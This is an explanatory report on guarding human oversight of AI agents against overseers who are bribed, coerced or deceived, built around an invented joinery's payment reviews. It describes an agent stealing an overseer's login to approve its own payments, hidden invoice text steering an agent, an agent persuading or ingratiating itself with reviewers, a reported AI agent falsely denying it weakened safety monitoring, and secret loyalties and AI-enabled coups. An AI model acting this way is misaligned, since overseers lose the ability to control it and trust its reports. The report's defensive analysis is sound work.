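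A Swiss-style safety exercise, in which staff look for mistakes planted in a mock patient room, can reveal which steps people skip. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants found or avoided a median of six of eight dangers but performed only one of the seven steps of a double-check. Judged by the first result alone, the ward would have seemed to be doing fairly well.

The owner should therefore ask Roth to review only the largest payments, and to do so before she sees Keller's answer. The software can hide his notes until she records her verdict, then show them and let her change an approval to a refusal. If she wants to change a refusal to an approval, the payment goes to the owner.

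### Building distrust into oversight

Organisations test overseers and add second reviewers because a trusted person may fail. Laux argues that they should design the whole of oversight with that possibility in mind. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because its elections, courts and divided powers guard against bad rulers. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six for overseeing AI, mainly in public bodies.

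The first is justification, which means an organisation should have evidence, ideally from experiments, that its overseers can do the job. Seeded tests can provide it. Such evidence is easier to get when the harm to be prevented is lost money than when it is unfair decisions, because people disagree about what is fair.

Under periodical mandates, auditors rotate so that they don't grow too close to the companies they audit. Laux applies this only to people who review decisions afterwards, and concedes that rotation can leave them with less experience. If the owner replaced Roth every year, no accountant would stay long enough to recognise an unusual invoice.

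Collective decisions make it harder for one dishonest or biased person to determine the outcome. Laux notes that two people are almost always too few for individual mistakes to cancel out, and that groups can also amplify their members' errors. Much also depends on the voting rule. If three independent reviewers each miss 30% of frauds and a majority must refuse a payment to block it, 21.6% of frauds get through. With two such reviewers who can each block a payment alone, only 9% get through. But if each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of honest payments, the pair blocks almost 10% of them, while the majority of three blocks less than 1%. The joinery might prefer the pair for large payments to new accounts, and a supplier with thousands of routine cases might prefer the three.

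Laux's fourth principle limits the powers of each institution so that no single body controls all oversight. A supplier that writes the tests, marks them and reports the scores would violate it. Laux suggests that oversight bodies with comparable expertise should check one another, perhaps as competitors.

The remaining two are accountability and transparency. People harmed by poor oversight should be able to appeal or sue, but that is hard if they don't know how the oversight works. So Laux wants organisations to disclose whether a human is really involved, whether the overseers rely on AI, and how the overseers performed in tests. For the joinery's owner, a supplier's published test scores would be more useful than its assurance that "experts review every payment", if it also published examples of the tests.

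Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence. The principles come from political theory, and Laux doesn't report a trial of them. In the Gujarat experiment, random assignment and repeat measurements made auditors more honest. This supports the general approach, but the experiment tested only a few of the proposed measures.

### Whether testing drives out good will

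Keller has kept the joinery's books honestly for years, so he might reasonably take offence when the owner sends him false invoices to see whether he can be fooled. Nagin and colleagues warn that heavy-handed monitoring can make employees think their managers expect them to cheat, and that people who took pride in doing the job well may stop caring. Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, also warn that monitoring and punishment can lower productivity and morale.

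The call-centre results support part of this objection. Many employees stayed honest when checks seemed to become rarer, so fear of being caught can't have been their only reason. If harsh testing made these employees feel badly treated, some might start cheating when they could. But others did cheat when checks seemed rarer, and the employer couldn't have identified them by their job prospects, so without tests it would have had to rely on them too.

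Rahman quotes accounts of police departments that dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. That kind of test offers a temptation, and an honest officer may resent what it implies about him. A false invoice doesn't tempt Keller. It is more like a fire drill, and it shows him whether he would have caught a fraud, which he otherwise rarely finds out. Riz à Porta and colleagues make the same point about screeners, who almost never see a real bomb, and cite research showing that feedback on performance helps to motivate people.

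Penalties can undermine testing. The call-centre company deducted bad pledges from pay but generally went no further, because donors sometimes changed their minds and an honest employee could look like a cheat. Tests of attention are just as noisy. An excellent overseer who catches 90% will miss about four tests out of 41, and if each miss loses them a bonus, they may start refusing anything unusual. Rahman's scheme needs rewards that depend on the results, but the owner can keep those rewards small by testing often, and can assess Keller on several months of tests rather than a single afternoon.

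She may also be able to rely less on secrecy over time. *Dynamic mediation and moral hazard* (Vong, 2025) models a long-serving worker with a series of short-term clients. The best arrangement starts with secret, random instructions that sometimes allow the worker to shirk, and eventually replaces them with open rules. The model doesn't include an overseer being tested, so it is only a loose guide to Keller's case.

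The owner can most simply show Keller that the tests aren't an accusation by taking them too. Roth can slip a few tests among the large payment requests she reviews. She can also spend some days answering the same requests as Keller, under her usual working conditions and without seeing his answers. Her score would show her how many dangerous requests she would stop herself, which she has so far had to guess when deciding whether to delegate.

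## Guarding against overseers who are bribed, coerced or deceived

Tom Keller could catch every seeded test and still let a fraud through on purpose. If a fraudster pays him to approve a particular invoice, he knows that invoice isn't a test, and he can keep refusing every other suspicious one.

The joinery owner's trust in the overseer could prove misplaced in five ways. The overseer could abuse his access for his own purposes, take a bribe or give in to a threat. Somebody could impersonate him, or the AI agent could mislead him despite his best efforts. Only abuse and bribery require a dishonest overseer, so an owner who picks an honest one is still exposed to the other three.

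### Where an attacker could get in

Security engineers often look for weaknesses in software by going through it from an attacker's point of view. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, do the same for human oversight. Most of them work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They use STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of attack, and ask which of the conditions for effective oversight each one damages. The examples from the joinery are invented:

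| Kind of attack | Example at the joinery | What it damages |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (using a false identity) | A thief logs in as Keller | Keller's control over what happens in his name |
| Tampering | Hidden text in an invoice changes how the agent behaves | His understanding of the agent |
| Repudiation (doing something forbidden without leaving a trace) | Keller takes a bribe and deletes the log entry | His intention to protect the joinery |
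| Information disclosure | A thief reads the joinery's approval rules | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | A flood of traffic cuts Keller off from the payment software | His power to intervene |
| Elevation of privilege | The agent gains the same rights as Keller and overrides his refusals | His power to intervene |

Ditz and colleagues also list the ways an attacker could get into the system. These include the logins of users and overseers, and also the overseer's superiors, whom a small firm could easily overlook. Keller expects to follow the owner's instructions, so anyone who can pass for the owner can influence him. The attacker may also be the AI. An agent that found Keller's login details could approve its own requests, and the log would show them as approved by him.

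Ditz and colleagues recommend mostly technical defences, such as encryption and software that detects intruders. Against bribery, they suggest training, clear rules on conflicts of interest and a duty to disclose them. These measures may help an overseer who hasn't realised that a gift is meant to influence him, but they won't stop one who knowingly takes a bribe. They call their list a minimum and don't estimate how likely each attack is.

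### Overseers who abuse their access

Ring, which Amazon owns, makes cameras for use in and around the home. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Ring had let every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, watch any customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. Over about three months in 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women's cameras, many of them in bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring's systems didn't detect this. A colleague noticed and reported him, but her supervisor at first replied that it was normal for an engineer to look at so many accounts.

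Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. Amazon denied that Ring had broken the law and said it had fixed the problems years earlier. According to the commission, Ring could not tell how often other employees had done the same, because it had not monitored who watched what.

The sign of this kind of abuse is that someone opens records they don't need for a task. An employer can detect this only by keeping a log of who opens records and having someone outside the team read it. A better safeguard is to give people access to records only while a task requires them. The joinery's software could show Keller a supplier's bank details while a payment to that supplier awaits his answer, then hide them.

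A company guarding against insiders has to search its meeting rooms as well as its records, because a hidden microphone leaves no entry in an access log. On 9 October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that month that OpenAI had seen no sign of anyone accessing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

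### Overseers who take bribes

Criminals bribed customer support staff outside the United States to copy customer data from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and in May 2025 demanded $20 million from the company in return for not releasing it. Coinbase refused and, as Roberts (2025) reported, offered the same sum to anyone who turned the criminals in. Fortune (2025) reported that the criminals had been approaching support agents since December 2024, and that the theft affected more than 69,000 customers. Customers have sued TaskUs, an outsourcing company that supplied support staff, for negligence, but TaskUs rejects the claims.

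The support agents couldn't move money. Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) says the theft exposed no passwords or private keys, the codes that control a customer's coins. But the criminals learned enough to pose as Coinbase employees and talk customers into sending them funds. Coinbase expected the episode to cost between $180 million and $400 million, according to Arab News' *Coinbase warns of up to $400 million hit from cyberattack* (2025). That is roughly $2,600 to $5,800 per affected customer. White notes in a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry that the support agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, so the theft of one customer's data could cost Coinbase about as much as a year of an agent's pay.

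Paganini (2025) reports in *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* that Coinbase had already caught support staff opening data without authorisation in earlier months, and had dismissed them and increased its fraud monitoring. White adds that outside researchers had complained for months about scammers who seemed to have inside information. Dismissing an employee who took a bribe does not stop the criminals from approaching another. An anonymous source told Fortune that the same hackers had also targeted other outsourcing companies, sometimes successfully.

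A daily limit on how many customer records each agent could open might have contained the damage. At 40 records a day, one agent would have needed 1,725 working days, or about seven years, to copy 69,000. The criminals would have needed to bribe many more people, any of whom might have reported them. None of these agents oversaw an AI, but reviewers at an AI supplier could have similar access for similar pay.

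### The price of silence

The criminals in the Coinbase case were outsiders, but the person being supervised can also bribe the supervisor. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation in which an agent does the work, a supervisor observes how well, and a principal relies on the supervisor's report. If nobody can make secret payments, a fixed salary is enough to keep the supervisor honest, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying. It is no longer enough once the agent can secretly reward the supervisor.

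Suppose a timber supplier bills the joinery 2,000 euros for wood it never delivered, and Keller has the delivery note that proves it. The supplier would pay him up to 2,000 euros to lose the note. The owner could prevent this by promising Keller at least 2,000 euros for such proof. But if she would also stop buying from a dishonest supplier, costing it another 6,000 euros in future profit, the supplier would pay Keller up to 8,000 euros to stay silent. A harsher penalty for the supplier makes cheating less attractive, but it also raises the bribe the owner has to match.

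She may not have to match the whole bribe in cash. If Keller thinks there is a 20% chance that the bribe will come out, and losing his job and reputation would cost him 30,000 euros, the risk offsets 6,000 euros of the bribe. His conscience or a reward has to make up only the remaining 2,000. The reward also has to depend on proof, because otherwise he could earn it by inventing overcharges.

The other remedy is to give the agent less to gain from hiding information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), published when Tirole won the Nobel prize in economics, describes this for regulators who supervise companies. A company that stands to lose less when the regulator learns its true costs will pay less to conceal them. The limits on Keller's authority work similarly, since nobody will pay him 8,000 euros for an approval worth 500.

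Tirole expects most bribes to be favours rather than money, because a cash payment is evidence if somebody discovers it. A defence contractor, for example, can offer a civil servant a job and justify the offer by citing his talent. Tirole also cites research on the French state tobacco monopoly, where foremen covered for their workers and got a more peaceful workshop in return. Such exchanges are easier between people who expect to deal with each other for years. Tirole therefore sees an advantage in rotating supervisors, as Laux does for auditors, and in hiring outsiders who will soon leave.

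An agent can also bribe a supervisor not to investigate at all, before the supervisor has found anything to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) include this kind of bribe in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* and find that the principal can ignore it when supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost. A five-minute phone call to a supplier probably meets that condition, but a week spent reconstructing what an AI agent did across several systems may not.

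If Keller approves a payment faster than usual, or without his normal phone call, he may have been bribed, but he may equally have been busy. The owner would learn more by having Roth recheck a random sample of Keller's approvals against the delivery notes, although that would give people a reason to bribe Roth too.

### When the checkers' checkers take bribes

In Rahman's restaurant example, the chain of checkers could end with Bob because secret tests gave him an incentive to count the money. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, points out that this solution is vulnerable to corruption between the owner and the person Bob watches. He instead studies a long chain in which each monitor checks the one before, and any two neighbours can make a secret deal.

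The first monitor can investigate a possible crime, which takes effort, or choose not to. He earns a reward if he reports a crime. A second monitor may then investigate whether that report was honest, a third whether the second's was, and so on. Anyone the next monitor accuses pays a fine. A monitor who finds real wrongdoing can offer to hide it for money.

To prevent a deal between the monitor and the culprit, the monitor's reward for reporting has to be at least as large as the fine the culprit would escape. But a large reward tempts the monitor to make accusations without investigating, so the fine for a false accusation has to be large too, and larger than the reward if investigations sometimes fail.

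Suppose the first monitor's reward is 1,000 euros and the next monitor always investigates but catches only 80% of false accusations. The fine for a false accusation then has to be at least 1,250 euros, because 80% of 1,250 is 1,000. A monitor who lied would pay up to 1,250 euros to avoid this fine, so the second monitor's reward has to be at least 1,250 euros. That requires a fine of at least 1,562.50 euros for the second monitor's false accusations, and so on. The eleventh monitor would need a reward of about 9,300 euros and the twenty-first about 87,000.

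Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit, as they do in every organisation, nobody in the chain of monitors investigates honestly. Some monitor in the chain has too little reason to do the work. The monitor before that one then has nothing to fear from lying, and the problem spreads back to the first.

The theorem assumes monitors without a conscience, and Strulovici takes it as evidence that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically. The theorem also assumes that each monitor is an employee who can profit from a deal. At the joinery, the chain of monitors is short and ends with the owner, who would lose the stolen money herself. No thief could afford to pay her more than he took from her. The staff of an AI supplier may have nobody above them who bears the customers' losses. Another layer of internal reviewers may therefore add little unless a customer, or someone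 else who would be harmed, can check the last layer.

Overseers may also be tempted to cheat in ways other than taking bribes. Vafaï's *Delegation and Opportunism* compares a principal who monitors an agent directly with one who delegates the monitoring. Delegation is better when only one form of misconduct is possible, but when several are possible, the principal may do strictly better without a supervisor. Strausz's finding that delegation is worthwhile even when the worker can bribe the supervisor therefore doesn't show that it is worthwhile when the overseer has more ways to cheat.

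A remedy for one kind of misconduct can encourage another. If the owner offers Keller 2,000 euros for proving an overcharge, she protects herself against bribes. But if he can forge a delivery note, he can threaten an honest supplier with a false accusation and demand money for dropping it. Before she offers him a reward, she should ask how he could earn it dishonestly.

### Overseers who act under threat

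In December 2004, robbers took about £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast. Only two officials acting together could open the bank's vault. The robbers, some dressed as police officers, went to both men's homes and held their families hostage. The next day the two officials went to work and helped empty the vault.

A reward would have been useless here, because no bonus outweighs the safety of someone's family. Requiring two people didn't help either, since the robbers knew who both were and where they lived. Calculations of how much a second reviewer helps assume that no common attacker is causing both reviewers' errors.

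An overseer under threat has good reason to act normally, so the signs may be slight. Keller might approve a payment at an unusual hour, or insist that it can't wait for Roth. The owner could give him a duress code that looks like an ordinary approval on his screen but holds the payment and alerts her. A compulsory delay for large payments would force an attacker to keep up the threat for longer. A large supplier, unlike the joinery, can wait until each sensitive request arrives and then assign it to a random reviewer in another city, so that attackers don't know in advance whom to threaten.

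### Why vetting is not enough

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan use the Northern Bank robbery in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) to show the limits of background checks. Both officials could have passed any check, because they were honest until the robbers took their families hostage. The guide collects mistakes made by nuclear plants, armies and other organisations with a great deal to protect. One of the most important is to assume that vetting is enough. Vetting examines a person's past, but debts, grievances and threats can arise after hiring.

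Vetting also misses people. Suppose one applicant in 200 would betray an employer, and vetting screens out 60% of these. A company that hires 100 vetted overseers still has an 18% chance of employing at least one person who would betray it, compared with 39% without vetting. On these figures, vetting is worth doing but isn't enough on its own.

Bunn and Sagan first warn organisations against assuming that betrayal happens only elsewhere. Two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984. Bunn and Sagan also warn against assuming that colleagues will recognise warning signs and act on them. A supervisor at Ring received a report of the abuse and at first explained it away. Coinbase acted on its warnings, but that didn't prevent the extortion attempt.

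Other mistakes are to rely on a single safeguard, assume that staff follow the rules, forget that insiders know how the system works and where it is weak, and assume that insiders won't conspire. Keller knows the amount above which Roth reviews payments and could keep a dishonest one just below it, so Roth's random sample should include small payments. Prevention will sometimes fail, so Bunn and Sagan also want organisations to plan how they would limit the damage. The joinery, for example, should know whom to ring at the bank at six in the evening.

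Disgruntled employees are more likely to turn on an organisation, so treating people well also helps protect it. Searching Keller's desk could therefore do more harm than good.

### Impersonated overseers

Data stolen through bribery at Coinbase helped callers impersonate others convincingly. A fraudster can also impersonate the people an overseer obeys. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong made 15 transfers totalling about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of the company's finance chief and several colleagues.

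Keller's security key makes it hard to impersonate him, but it wouldn't have helped at Arup, where the employee who made the transfers was authorised to make them. The joinery needs a rule that a call or message from the owner, however convincing, is never enough on its own to release a payment. Keller should ring the owner back on a number he already has, as he would with a supplier.

An approval that Keller doesn't remember is the clearest sign that someone has used his identity. Every Friday, the software could send him a list of his approvals through a channel the thief doesn't control and ask him to confirm them. If an approval comes during his holiday or from an unfamiliar device, the software should hold the payment at once, because the money may be gone by Friday.

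### An AI that misleads its overseer

OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had falsely denied weakening the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in October 2026. An honest overseer who believes such a denial does as much harm as an overseer who takes a bribe.

Parts of Tirole's model fit this situation. An AI agent knows more about its own actions than Keller does, and Keller knows more than the owner. Agents usually can't pay their overseers, though the joinery's could in principle, because it may spend up to 500 euros per order without asking. It can more easily do Keller something like a favour. By keeping its requests short, polite and quick to approve, it can make his day pleasant, much as the French tobacco workers did for their foremen. The agent could do this without intending to, because training on overseers' approvals could produce the same behaviour.

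Tirole's main remedy, a reward larger than the bribe, doesn't work against persuasion. A reward of 2,000 euros beats a bribe of 1,900 because Keller knows which answer is honest and only has to choose whether to give it. Persuasion changes what he thinks the honest answer is. If the agent convinces him that the new account belongs to the supplier, he will approve the payment however much the owner would pay him for exposing a fraud. The reward can still motivate him to check more carefully. Threatening to fine the agent achieves little, because the agent has no income to lose.

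The rising rewards in Strulovici's calculation come from the size of the bribes, so the calculation doesn't apply to an AI that only persuades. But persuasion poses a different problem, because the AI can reuse an argument for free. The explanation that convinces Keller may also convince Roth, and copies of the same agent can present it to overseers at thousands of other firms.

*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) briefly considers people who monitor one another and can talk to, but not pay, each other. It suggests penalising reviewers whose evaluations match too closely what the person under review knows. This is an idea for future work, not yet proved or tested, but the owner could easily adopt a mild form. She could require Keller to record, for each changed account, one fact that the agent couldn't have given him, such as the name of the person he spoke to at the supplier.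 If his notes only repeat the agent's phrases, he has probably relied on what it told him.

As a second safeguard, Roth can check the invoice and the bank records without seeing the agent's explanation. If she refuses payments that Keller approved after reading it, the owner should ask what in the explanation persuaded him. She can also have the agent start each week with no memory of who reviews its requests or what has convinced them before, which is much harder to do with a human employee. This ends the long relationship that Tirole worries about without replacing Keller.

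### When a few people oversee AI for millions

If Keller betrays the joinery, one firm suffers. If a reviewer at a large AI supplier does the same, every customer within that reviewer's reach may suffer. Suppose a million firms each stand to lose at most 50,000 euros to a dishonest overseer, and each overseer has a 1% chance of turning dishonest in a year, independently of the others. The firms could have their own bookkeepers, or they could share a team of ten:

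| Arrangement | Chance of any loss in a year | Largest loss from one betrayal | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million separate bookkeepers | Practically 100% | 50,000 euros | 500 million euros |
| Ten reviewers, each with access to all firms | 9.6% | 50 billion euros | 4.8 billion euros |
| Ten reviewers, each with access to a tenth of the firms | 9.6% | 5 billion euros | 500 million euros |
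| Ten reviewers, with any two needed for an approval | 0.4% | None, unless a second reviewer joins in | 210 million euros |

Giving all ten reviewers access to everything is the worst arrangement because any one of them can cause the whole loss. Dividing the customers among them brings the expected loss back to that of separate bookkeepers, but gives up the shorter waits of a shared team. Requiring two reviewers seems best, but the loss can again reach 50 billion if they conspire or one attacker threatens both.

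The table overstates the danger for payments, because no thief could move 50 billion euros unnoticed. It is more accurate for data, which a person can copy in minutes without removing anything. However, the constant 1% is too low for the shared team. A criminal has no reason to pay Keller more than he can steal from one joinery, but could offer a fortune to someone with access to a million firms. The $20 million that criminals demanded from Coinbase would have paid a support agent's reported salary for 4,000 years. But the supplier, unlike a firm of six, can afford a security department that watches for such approaches.

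In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, who controlled very capable AI could use it to seize power in a country, including an established democracy. In the past, anyone who tried this needed the help of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could stop the attempt if enough of them refused. If AI systems did these people's work, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

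Davidson and colleagues describe three ways overseers could misuse AI. Political or military leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The heads of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems that safety tests don't detect. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks while everyone else had weaker ones. In each case, the people who should oversee the AI are the ones misusing it, so it doesn't help if the AI reliably follows their instructions.

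They propose precautions like those for the joinery, but on a larger scale. AI companies should have rules that forbid such misuse, even by their own leaders, have their models audited for hidden loyalties, and give several independent parties access to their strongest systems. Governments should buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier.

One objection is that no single group could overpower the rest, because several companies are competing to build the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues reply that a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the reply's premise that a capable AI automatically gives its owner power, because institutions adopt new technology slowly and can restrict what it may do. But they too worry about concentration of power, and oppose limiting powerful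 AI to a few approved companies partly because that would create single points of failure.

Another objection to sharing access is that each additional party that can use a powerful system could misuse it or let it be stolen. Someone mainly worried about terrorists or spies would therefore want fewer people involved. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing only with selected institutions, which reduces this risk without removing it. How widely to share access depends on whether one fears insiders or outsiders more. The evidence from Ring and Coinbase involves far smaller temptations than control of a country.

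An AI company can reduce the danger from its own overseers without settling this dispute, by separating the power to stop an AI from the power to instruct it. A reviewer who can only refuse may cause delays, or fail to refuse when it matters, but can't give the AI a new task, so many people can safely hold that power. Instructions that change what the AI does for every customer should require approval from several people in different parts of the company, and leave a record that none of them can delete. The joinery's owner can do something similar by buying her agent from one company and having another review its payments. A dishonest employee at either company would then need help from someone at the other.
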